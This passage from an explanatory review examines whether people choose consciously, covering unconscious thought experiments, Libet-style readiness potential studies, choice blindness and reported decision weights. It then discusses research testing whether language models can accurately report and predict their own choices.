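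They estimated what supporters would expect from six experiments that supporters had published. Taken together, 62 per cent of choices in these were correct after distraction and 31 per cent after deliberation. In the new experiment, counting only each student's first choice, 55.2 per cent were correct after distraction and 55.6 per cent after deliberation. The Bayes factor was 7.83 in favour of no advantage for distraction, so someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 89 per cent confident that there is none (7.83 ÷ 8.83 ≈ 0.89). But this compares no advantage with a large one, and the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of two or three percentage points.

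Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results from experiments of this kind, including their own. Forty-five were not statistically significant, 12 favoured distraction and four favoured deliberation. The 12 came from the less precise studies, which tended to be small, and the largest effect came from an experiment with 32 people. The more precise studies found either no clear difference or an advantage for deliberation. Small samples are a particular problem here because each person usually makes only one choice, which is either right or wrong. With 20 people in a group, one person's lucky guess changes the result by five percentage points.

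The average effect was 0.15 standard deviations in favour of distraction. It fell to 0.02 when the researchers added ten results that journals or authors had probably left unpublished. Such corrections are imprecise, but an effect this small seems a poor basis for advice.

Three minutes of thinking probably made no difference because people had already made up their minds. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took 23 seconds on average, and in an earlier study by supporters of the theory, 60 per cent of participants had decided while still reading. If people had already decided, these experiments show little about the merits of deliberation or distraction.

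Dijksterhuis rejected the meta-analysis. In Scientific American's *Unconscious Thought Not So Smart after All*, he argues that its result would have been different if it had included every earlier experiment instead of a subset. It did leave out experiments on creativity, moral judgement and other topics, but the disputed claim was about choosing between options with many features. Scientific American reports that only one of the excluded experiments on such choices had claimed an advantage for distraction. A year earlier, Dijksterhuis had himself described the early advice to leave decisions to the unconscious as naïve in retrospect, and the effect as far from robust.

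Some later experiments suggest that easy distractions help and demanding ones don't. Waroquier and colleagues point out that this is hard to explain under the original theory. If unconscious thought had unlimited capacity and needed no attention, a harder puzzle should not interfere with it. An easy puzzle also leaves people free to think consciously about the cars.

### Medical decisions

Diagnosis is a better test in one respect, because a case usually has a correct answer that doesn't depend on how much weight anyone gives each factor. In 2010, de Vries and colleagues gave clinical psychology students two complicated case descriptions. Students who then spent four minutes on a word puzzle made more accurate diagnoses than students who spent the time thinking about the cases.

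Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, combined this study with the three others they could find that required medical knowledge. On average, distraction had no statistically significant effect. The results differed between experts and novices, but in the opposite direction from what Dijksterhuis had suggested. Distraction seemed to make experts slightly worse (*d* = −0.14) and novices slightly better (*d* = 0.24), although neither effect was clearly different from zero. Vadillo and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had produced the null result. Four studies with rather different methods can't settle the matter, but they give doctors no reason to distract themselves before making a diagnosis.

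### Four criteria for a test of awareness

Even if distraction did help, this would not show that people had weighed the cars unconsciously, because they could have thought about the cars while looking for words in a grid. An experimenter would have to find out what they were aware of. Newell and Shanks set four conditions for tests of awareness, and each excludes some well-known evidence.

Two of their examples come from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry such heavy penalties that players lose money in the long run. The other two pay $50 a card and leave players with a net gain. In 1997, Bechara and colleagues reported that people started to favour the good decks before they knew which ones were good.

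Bechara's test of awareness was not very sensitive. The group asked open questions, such as "tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", and found no relevant awareness before the 30th card. In 2004, Maia and McClelland asked people to rate each deck, estimate its winnings and say which they would choose if they could keep only one. By the 20th card, 85 per cent named a good deck. People usually start to favour the good decks at around the 40th card, so this suggests they know which decks are good before they start to favour them.

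A reliable test of awareness isn't affected by things that don't affect the behaviour. Persaud and colleagues had people bet on each card, assuming that they would bet more when they knew they had picked well. People favoured the good decks from about the 40th card but didn't bet more on them until about the 70th, so for about 30 cards they seemed to be choosing well without knowing it. But someone who hates losing money may bet low even when she knows the deck is good. When Konstantinidis and Shanks removed this problem, the bets closely matched the choices.

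Researchers also have to ask people a question that is relevant to how they chose. In an experiment from the 1970s, Nisbett and Wilson asked people to pick the best of several identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the pair on the far right, said it was better made and denied that its position had mattered. Newell and Shanks suggest that they went from left to right and preferred each pair to the one before unless it seemed worse. If so, they were judging quality, and position affected only the order in which they judged the pairs. This is plausible, but nobody asked the participants whether they had compared the stockings this way.

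Finally, the test has to be immediate. The psychologist Robin Hogarth sometimes can't remember whether he has taken his morning pill and has to check the container. If someone had asked him just after he swallowed it, he would have known. His later ignorance shows that he forgot, not that he took the pill unconsciously. Studies that ask people how much weight they gave each factor only after hundreds of judgements have the same weakness, because people may have forgotten by then.

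Newell and Shanks applied these criteria to research on judgement, unconscious thought, gambling and priming, and concluded that psychologists had greatly exaggerated unconscious influences on decisions. They think such influences, if they exist at all, have limited and narrow effects.

### Replies to Newell and Shanks

More than two dozen commentaries appeared with the article, and several complained about where it put the burden of proof. Hassin and Milyavsky imagine a species called the Snamuh, who have minds like ours but assume that their decisions are unconscious. When Snamuh scientists apply criteria as strict as the article's to the evidence for conscious influences, they find that unconscious processes might have contaminated all of it. They conclude that conscious influences, if they exist at all, are limited and narrow.

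Newell and Shanks answer that the two cases differ, because experimenters can change a conscious belief and watch the behaviour change. If you tell someone that a light switch is disconnected, she stops pressing it. This shows that beliefs she can report affect what she does, but not that they do so because they are conscious, or that nothing unconscious contributed.

The Snamuh are a good reminder that a lack of proof for unconscious influences does not prove their absence. This point helps unconscious thought theory less, because the Bayes factor is direct evidence against the large advantage that its supporters had reported.

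Uhlmann also points out that researchers usually infer that people are unaware of something because a test failed to detect awareness, so a sceptic can always say that the test wasn't good enough. One solution is to look for behaviour that awareness would have prevented. Persaud and McLeod briefly showed people one of two possible items and told them to name the other one. When the item appeared for long enough, people followed the instruction. When it appeared very briefly, they named the item they had been shown more often than chance would predict. They must have processed it to some extent, but if they had been aware of it they would have given the other answer. This is much better evidence of unawareness than a test that fails to detect awareness, although naming the wrong item is much simpler than weighing 12 features of four cars.

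The philosophers Ogilvie and Carruthers accept that people often know which factors matter, but deny that this makes the factors conscious at the moment of choice. A gambler may pick a deck because it feels right, and rely on the same feeling when an experimenter asks her to rate the deck. Her rating would be accurate even though no conscious judgement about the deck had led her to pick it. Ogilvie and Carruthers cite patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion, who know what the decks pay but keep choosing badly. Similarly, the commuter can say at once that the bridge is quicker, but this doesn't show that she was thinking about journey time when she turned at the junction.

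Newell and Shanks concede that it is hard to show that what people report caused their choices. But they point out that in one study, sweating, the usual measure of emotional reactions to the decks, did not differ between good and bad decks until about the 80th card, long after people had begun to choose well. That counts against sweating as the cause of the choices, though a feeling could guide people without making them sweat.

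Sher and Winkielman think unconscious processes are much less mysterious if "unconscious" just means that a person can't report them. Any mind that can report only some of its processes will have others that influence behaviour without being reportable. Experiments by McLaren and colleagues may be an example. People learned by trial and error to sort green squares with two keys, without being told that the squares differed in brightness. Those who worked out that brightness mattered did better as the differences became more extreme. Those who couldn't say what mattered did best with squares slightly more extreme than the ones they had learned on, and worse with squares beyond that, as pigeons do. McLaren and colleagues admit that their test of awareness was not very sensitive. But the groups it separated behaved in clearly different ways, and an insensitive test alone doesn't explain why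 one group behaved like pigeons.

Newell and Shanks claim that thinking and reporting are much more closely connected than many psychologists believe, though they do not deny that people's reports could fail to match their thinking. The evidence about complicated choices seems to support their claim.

Newell and Shanks's reply on habits is less convincing. Bernacer and colleagues had proposed that habits involve decisions people make without awareness but can take back under conscious control at any time. Newell and Shanks doubt that habits involve decisions at all. They say a pianist does not decide to play each note, because deciding means weighing different outcomes and habits involve no weighing. This definition is stricter than the neutral one they began with, which the commuter's turn towards the bridge could easily meet. Her turn would meet the stricter one only if the toll and the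 ten minutes still affected which way she turned.

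## Brain recordings made before a person reports deciding

People can report a decision only after making it, so their reports alone are a poor guide to when it happened. Neuroscientists have therefore recorded brain activity and compared its timing with the moment when people say they became aware of deciding. If the activity that produces a movement starts before that moment, the conscious decision seems to come too late to start the movement. In that case, either people don't choose such movements or choosing doesn't have to be conscious.

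### Libet's clock experiment

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, reported the best-known experiment of this kind, which relied on data from five college students. Each trial had four steps:

1. A spot of light moved around the edge of a screen like the second hand of a clock, but it completed a turn in 2.56 seconds.
2. The student waited for one full turn and then, at any moment, quickly bent the fingers or wrist of the right hand. In most sessions, the instructions were to let the urge to move arise by itself, without planning.
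3. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity, and electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active.
4. The student reported where the spot had been when he or she first became aware of wanting to move.

A single scalp recording is too noisy to show much, so the researchers lined up 40 recordings at the moment the muscle became active and averaged them. The average showed a readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that Kornhuber and Deecke had discovered in 1965.

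| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, when students had planned some of the movements | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in most sets of unplanned movements | 535 ms |
| Student reports first wanting to move | 204 ms |
| Student reports actually moving | 86 ms |

In most sets of unplanned movements, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the students reported wanting to move. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision to act. But in five of the 25 unplanned sets, the main build-up began only about 270 milliseconds before the movement, and on average 87 milliseconds before the students reported wanting to move.

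The students gave their reports within seconds, as Newell and Shanks's criteria for testing awareness require, but the reports may not have been very reliable. On average, the students reported moving at a time slightly before their muscles became active. They also reported feeling a faint pulse on the hand about 50 milliseconds before it occurred. *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* found that changing the clock changes the times people report. But correcting for the 50 milliseconds would widen the gap between the brain activity and the reported decision, and only an error several times that size, in the opposite direction, would close it.

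A more serious problem is that Libet and colleagues took the start of the readiness potential to be the start of the act. Some brain activity must come before every conscious decision, unless decisions come from outside the brain. An experimenter needs evidence that the early activity determines what the person will do to show that the brain has already decided.

### Predicting a left or right press

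Libet's students had only one movement to make, so his experiment could not test whether the readiness potential predicts which option a person will choose. Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, gave people two buttons and scanned them with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed the left or right button, then indicated which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They waited 21.6 seconds on average before pressing, and reported making most of their decisions in the last second before the press.

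The researchers trained a computer program to distinguish the brain patterns that came before left and right presses. Using patterns from the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, the program could predict better than chance whether a person would press left or right, seven seconds before the person reported deciding. Since blood oxygen lags behind brain activity, Soon and colleagues estimated that the real lead was up to ten seconds, which is too long to be explained by a mistake in reading a clock.

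The predictions were not very accurate, however. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* gives their accuracy as 55 to 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

An accuracy of 60 per cent could arise in several ways. The brain might settle the choice early in a fifth of trials, with the program guessing in the rest (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60). Early activity might make one option slightly more likely in every trial but leave the decision open. Or the brain might always settle the choice early, with the scanner picking up the pattern badly. We can't tell from the accuracy alone which is right, but a slight leaning is enough to explain it. A waiter who knows that a customer slightly prefers tea can predict her order better than chance before she has chosen anything.

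### How averaging can produce a slow rise

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, questioned whether the readiness potential is a sign of an early decision at all. In their model, activity in the brain's movement areas drifts up and down at random, and a movement follows when it happens to cross a threshold. In each small step of time, Δt, the activity changes like this:

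change in activity = (*I* − *k* × activity) × Δt + *c* × random number × √Δt

Here *I* is a steady push that comes from knowing one has to move sooner or later, *k* is a leak that pulls the activity back down, and *c* sets the size of the random fluctuations. Schurger and colleagues used 0.11 for *I* and 0.5 for *k*, so the push and the leak balance when the activity is at 0.11 ÷ 0.5, or 0.22. This is below the threshold of 0.298, so the push alone never produces a movement, and random fluctuations have to carry the activity the rest of the way to the threshold.

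A simpler version shows why averaging produces a slow rise. Suppose a coin toss moves the level up or down by one at every tick, and a movement follows as soon as the level reaches 5. One tick before any movement, the level must have been 4. Two ticks before, it must have been 3, because a level of 5 would already have triggered the movement. Three ticks before, it was either 2 or 4, and earlier still it could have been much lower. If you line up thousands of these movements and average the levels that preceded them, you get a smooth curve that climbs towards 5.

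But the movement was not yet settled two ticks before it happened. When the level is at 3, the next two tosses take it to 5 only one time in four. The experimenter lines up the recordings on movements, so the average includes only the cases in which the level kept rising.

If the model is right, the decision to move at that moment comes when the activity crosses the threshold, which Schurger and colleagues put at about 150 milliseconds before the movement. Their participants reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds before it, on average, so the decision and the reported urge would come at about the same time. The researchers chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, and found that the same settings closely reproduced the early part of the readiness potential. They accept that this doesn't prove the model. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing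 for intentions*, note that a rival model can also reproduce the shape of the readiness potential and the waiting times. In that model, activity climbs in a straight line, at a speed that varies from trial to trial.

### Interrupting people before they move

Experimenters can avoid looking only at movements by interrupting people at random. Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task but sometimes played a click, after which the participant had to press a button at once. If activity is always drifting, people should respond faster when the click comes while it is close to the threshold. The voltage before the click was indeed more negative when people responded quickly than when they responded slowly. They couldn't have been preparing for a click they didn't expect, and the researchers excluded the few trials in which people said they had been about to move anyway.

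Gavenas and colleagues told 24 students to press the space bar whenever they liked after about three seconds. If a tone interrupted them, they were to hold back and say whether they had been preparing to press. Two earlier studies using interruptions had linked the readiness potential to people's reports of preparing or intending to move, which suggested that it might reflect a conscious intention after all. Gavenas and colleagues suspected that some people in such experiments had been too close to moving to stop, so they separated out the trials in which a student pressed within 200 milliseconds of the tone.

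Among the 20 students who had a clear readiness potential, activity before the tone in the remaining trials was the same whether they said yes or no, with a Bayes factor of about 11 in favour of no difference. When the researchers added the failures to stop back to the "yes" answers, a build-up appeared before those answers.

This result also fits poorly with the traditional view. When Gavenas and colleagues simulated an unconscious decision that starts a steady rise, the simulation predicted more build-up before "yes" answers than before "no" answers. A random build-up fitted better, provided that the students based their answers on brain activity just after the tone. If they did, the answer "I was preparing to press" is partly a response to being interrupted. That would be a problem for any test of intention that interrupts people to ask what they intend, but it is inferred from a model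 and a fairly small experiment.

### Choices that matter to the person

The value test of choice can't be applied to Libet's and Soon's experiments, because no moment is better than another for Libet's students to bend their wrists and neither button is better for Soon's participants to press. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared arbitrary choices like these with choices that people cared about. They analysed recordings from 18 people, who saw the names of two charitable causes and pressed a key on the left or right. In some blocks of trials, the participants chose which cause should receive $1,000. In others, both causes would receive $500 whichever key they pressed.

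People took 2.33 seconds on average to decide when the choice mattered and 0.99 seconds when it didn't. They picked the cause they had rated higher beforehand 91 per cent of the time when the choice mattered and 52 per cent when it didn't. So the $1,000 choices clearly pass the value test, while the arbitrary ones are close to chance.

The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary presses, but the average signal before the choices that mattered was not reliably different from zero. Maoz and colleagues think the readiness potential was most likely absent before those choices, but they allow that it may only have been much weaker. The second interpretation seems better, because five of the 18 people still showed a reliable downward slope before the choices that mattered, compared with 14 before the arbitrary ones.

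People deliberated longer over the $1,000, which might have hidden the signal, so the researchers compared each person's faster important choices with their slower arbitrary ones. The response times for these choices differed by only about a quarter of a second, and the difference in the readiness potential remained. A later signal that reflects preparation to move a particular hand was the same for both kinds of choice, so the difference probably didn't come from the key press itself.

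Maoz and colleagues extended Schurger's model to explain this. In their version, the values of the options drive important choices, and random fluctuations take over only when the values don't matter. If that is right, Libet's result may not apply to choosing a career or a route to work. But the researchers didn't measure when people became aware of deciding, and they say they have not shown that consciousness is more involved in important choices. Other brain activity must have led up to those choices, and it may have been unconscious.

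Researchers still disagree about the readiness potential. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, cite earlier reports that it is larger before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones, the opposite of what Maoz's group found. Their own experiment examined how a decision builds up. They asked 49 people to collect colourful balloons for a party. Sometimes a balloon offered a choice of two colours, and sometimes only one. People pressed the same key as soon as they had decided, then indicated the colour.

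Two signals, a positive voltage towards the back of the head and a fall in rhythmic activity over the movement areas, seemed to build up to a threshold. Each changed faster before quick decisions than before slow ones, but reached about the same level just before the key press in both cases. If free choices form gradually like this, brain activity that starts before awareness may be part of weighing the options rather than the result of a decision already made. However, the signals looked much the same when there was only one colour to accept, so they may track how people commit to an answer, whether or not they weighed anything to reach it.

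### What the participants had already decided

As *The performance of mind* (2026) points out, Libet's students had already made a conscious decision to move before each trial, and only their awareness of the exact timing came late. They had a conscious distal intention to bend the wrist at some point, and the clock measured when they noticed a proximal intention to bend it now. They were rather like the man who plans to post a letter when he passes a mailbox, except that they had agreed to wait for an urge.

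Schurger and colleagues give the example of someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach while she reads the newspaper. Sooner or later she will take a sip, and a random fluctuation may explain why she reaches for the cup now and not half a second later. It would be strange to conclude that she didn't choose to drink the coffee. They add that if she is about equally hungry and thirsty, a fluctuation might tip her towards a muffin instead. The fluctuation would then affect which option she takes, but only because her reasons for the two are evenly matched.

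When the commuter first compared the routes, she had stronger reasons to take the bridge. A fluctuation in brain activity might affect exactly when she starts to turn the wheel, but it can't explain why she turns towards the bridge every morning.

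## Comparing what people and language models say about their choices with what they do

If a passenger asks the commuter why she takes the bridge, she will say it is quicker. She may be remembering her reason or inferring a plausible one, as the passenger could. This matters for the access test of choice, because someone who has to infer her reasons may not have been aware of them when she chose. Psychologists have tried to find out whether people remember or infer their reasons by comparing what people say about their choices with the choices themselves. Researchers have since put similar questions to language models.

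### Inferring reasons instead of observing them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When people are asked for a reason, they report what would plausibly cause that kind of behaviour. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that none of his enemies had been there. Such reports are sometimes correct, but in Nisbett and Wilson's view only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

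In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the share of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

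The stocking study that Newell and Shanks reinterpret comes from the same article. The 52 shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, without noticing that position affected their choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might know that she was comparing the stockings for quality without knowing why the pair on the far right looked best. This is a fair point, but her report would still leave out the effect of position on her choice.

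Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies did not show that people could never be right. They also proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

Nisbett and a colleague had applied this standard in an experiment where women read a job application. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant's intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed what effect such details would have.

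The researchers calculated correlations between the answers and the real effects. A correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they show no such pattern. For intelligence, the women's reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders' guesses reached 0.98. For the other three ratings, the women's correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders did about as badly. But each correlation compares averages for only five details, and a detail's average effect on a group is weak evidence of how it affected any one woman.

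### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be right. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Three times, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

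Participants objected at once to only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. Including what they said in interviews afterwards, they detected at most 26 per cent. They explained choosing the swapped faces as confidently, and in as much detail, as they explained their real choices. Some gave reasons that fitted only the wrong face, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as the smile one participant praised while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice "choice blindness".

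In other studies, people also rarely objected at the time but mentioned many more of the swaps later. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore objected immediately to 16.9 per cent of 160 swaps. By the time the researchers had asked whether there had been any problems, three-quarters had mentioned at least one swap. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that people who had to identify someone detected 18.9 per cent of 238 swaps at once and 60.9 per cent at some point. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers altered people's ratings instead, and participants noticed 40.5 per cent of 264 changes.

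In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that people often notice a swap and say nothing. They may think they pressed the wrong key, feel awkward about accusing the experimenter, or not care. The researchers tested 64 people on a computer, with eight swaps in 30 choices, and measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they mentioned the swap.

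Johansson, however, told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up as the reason participants didn't report swaps. A wider pupil shows that a person's brain registered the mismatch, but not that the person consciously noticed it. Many participants in the pupil experiments later identified swaps they had not reported, but only after the researchers had told them about the swaps. The original detection rate of 13 per cent is probably too low, though it is hard to say by how much. Whatever the true rate, some participants gave reasons that fitted only the wrong face, which shows that people can convincingly explain a choice they never made.

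### Estimating weights from a hundred choices

None of these experiments measured how much each consideration affected a person's choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* by having each person make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it.

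If someone takes all nine attributes into account, the value of an option is a weighted sum, as it was for the car buyer who cared most about fuel economy. But a home can score anything from 0 to 1 on an attribute, and the weights run from −1 to 1, because some attributes count against a home. Suppose only three attributes matter to someone:

| Attribute | Weight | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|---|
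| Size | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen quality | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Nearby traffic | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Value** | | **0.38** | **0.48** |

Home A's value is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) − (0.5 × 0.8), or 0.38. She picks home B, although home A is larger. A single choice reveals very little about her weights, since someone who cared only about kitchens would also pick B. But 100 choices between different homes rule out most combinations of weights, and the researchers could calculate which weights best predicted each person's choices. They then asked people how much they had cared about each attribute and compared these reported weights with the calculated ones.

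The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of films. A correlation does not depend on scale, so someone who reported every weight at half its true size would still have a correlation of 1. But the reported weights were fairly close to the estimated ones in absolute terms, differing by 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21 on average.

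Some people had used just one attribute to choose, so they could score 1 simply by naming it. This was true of about half of those choosing homes and only 15 per cent of those choosing films. Excluding these people lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People were less accurate about their method of choosing. Someone might go by a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she cares about, or note which home is better on each attribute but not by how much, rather than calculate a full weighted sum. Combinations of these shortcuts, together with the full weighted sum, gave six possible methods. Between 35 and 47 per cent of people identified their own method correctly, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing. Only 40 per cent had used the full weighted sum. Morris and colleagues point out that earlier researchers assumed everybody used it, and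 so probably misjudged how much people knew.

### Choosers, observers and experts

Morris and colleagues applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard in two further studies, bringing the total to five studies with 1,144 people. Each observer saw all the choices that one of the original participants had made and tried to work out that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for films, and the observers were also less likely to identify the right method. The choosers therefore passed a harder test than the one in the job-application experiment, where the outsiders had only a brief description to go on.

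The choosers were more accurate than decision scientists expected. When Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. However, the scientists correctly predicted that 36 per cent of people would identify the method.

The choosers may have been more accurate than the observers because they already knew their own preferences, not because they noticed how they chose. A woman who has always hated small flats could correctly report giving size a large weight without noticing anything about these choices. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. But a chooser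 could also decide after a few pairs to go mainly by size, and later remember that decision. She would then be aware of her rule, but not necessarily of applying it each time.

### Why both sets of results can be right

People can know what generally matters to them and still explain a particular choice wrongly. In a choice-blindness experiment, the participant explains a choice she didn't make, so she has no real weighing of options to describe. Her answer shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone knows how she made a choice, but it doesn't show that her explanations of real choices are wrong. She might know that she tends to prefer smiling faces and still fail to notice that she is holding the wrong photograph.

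The tasks also differ in how easily people can name what mattered. Morris and colleagues gave people a table listing every attribute, whereas the features of a face aren't labelled. They accept that people may be less aware of attributes that aren't listed for them, as is the case in most real choices.

Some influences on a choice, such as an option's position, are not attributes of the options. Morris and colleagues randomly varied which home appeared in which position, so a slight preference for one side would have had little effect on the estimated weights. Someone could report all nine weights perfectly without knowing that she also favoured the home on the right. The shoppers made this kind of mistake about the stockings.

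If someone had asked the commuter to choose between routes in 100 pairs when she started her job, she could probably have said how much the toll and the ten minutes mattered to her. What she says now is harder to check because she takes the same road every morning, and a researcher can't estimate how much each factor matters to her from choices that never vary. The researcher would have to change the toll or the traffic and see whether she changed her route.

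### Language models trained to hold random weights

A language model can easily produce reasons for its answers, having learned from an enormous amount of text what people say when they explain themselves. A plausible explanation is therefore even weaker evidence of access in a model than in a person. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. Morris was one of the researchers, and the experiment closely resembles his work on people:

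1. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with a different type of choice to make, and gave each character random weights on five attributes. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat, and he was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.
2. They trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never mentioned the weights.
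3. The models made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated from these which weights the models had actually learned.
4. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute as they decided for Macbeth, without letting them state a decision.

The weights were random, so the models could not work them out from common sense. Nor could the models infer them from their own choices, because those choices were in different conversations. Yet the weights they reported correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not had this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

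The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to imagine, the correlation also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

So the training generalised, at least to other choices of this sort. But the test with new characters lacks the main strength of the original one, because common sense can guide both a model's choice and its report when it decides, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The training may just have taught the models to express common sense more accurately as a set of weights.

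Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models were about as accurate as people. The comparison is rough, because the people reported on nine attributes and the models on five. The models were also answering as a character, so a model that correctly reports the weight Macbeth gives each attribute may have learned a fact about Macbeth rather than how it makes its own decisions.

### Models' reports about their own behaviour

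Plunkett and colleagues built on two earlier experiments. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, although none of the examples included such a description. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers, and found that each model predicted its own answers better than other models could. This test applies Nisbett and Wilson's standard, with a second model as the outsider. However, a model might pass by silently working out its answer and then reporting on it, which would reveal nothing about why it gives that answer.

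Later tests have been less favourable. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models questions such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer, then made the change to find out. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a simple arithmetic problem and said that adding a misleading statement would not change their answer. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten.

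A high score on such questions can be misleading. If a model changes its answer in only 5 per cent of cases, it can be right 95 per cent of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtracted the score that a simple rule of this kind would get:

skill = the model's score − the simple rule's score

A model that scores 0.97 when the rule scores 0.95 has a skill of 0.02. By this measure, current models had a little skill at predicting themselves. Training improved this skill in three families of models. But a trained Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model could, so Llama's predictions apparently depended little on any special access to itself. However, Qwen and a third model, GPT-OSS, did show an advantage in predicting themselves on one task.

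*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, explains why people keep asking models to explain themselves. Anyone can do it in an ordinary chat, without special tools or access to the model's internal workings. Researchers have already trained models to report their reasoning, their objectives and what training has changed in them. But such reports are useful only if someone checks a good sample of them against the models' behaviour.

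### Accurate reports, access and awareness

An accurate report shows that the speaker has information about the choice, but there are several ways to get it. If an outsider can describe the choice just as accurately, inference is enough to explain the speaker's accuracy. If the speaker does better, as in Morris's studies, she must have information the outsider lacks, but she may have stored it earlier. People can say how tall they are without measuring themselves, and a model might have stored "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" during training and repeat it without monitoring how it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they don't know whether their models introspected.

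Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in the strong sense requires a system to represent its own internal states as such, in addition to having private information. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total activity inside a model passes some threshold. The rule could be very accurate without representing anything about the model's state.

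Singh and colleagues tested this distinction on an earlier finding that Claude models could sometimes tell when researchers had altered their internal activity to insert a concept. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The four models they tested often reported an alteration on these trials too, even after clear instructions about the difference. The models seemed to be detecting something unusual rather than interference specifically. The original Claude model was not available for this test and may have done better.

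Even introspection in this strong sense would not show that a model is conscious of anything. Shanks's working definition of awareness as reportable knowledge is reasonable for people because everyone already accepts that people are conscious, and their reports help to establish which things in their minds they are conscious of. With a language model, the question is whether it is conscious at all, and even correct reports that met all of Newell and Shanks's criteria would not answer it.

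Ogilvie and Carruthers's point about the gamblers also applies to the people in Morris's studies. Someone may be right that size mattered most to her, even if by the sixtieth pair of homes she was picking the larger one without thinking about it.

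## Experiments that separate habits from goal-directed actions

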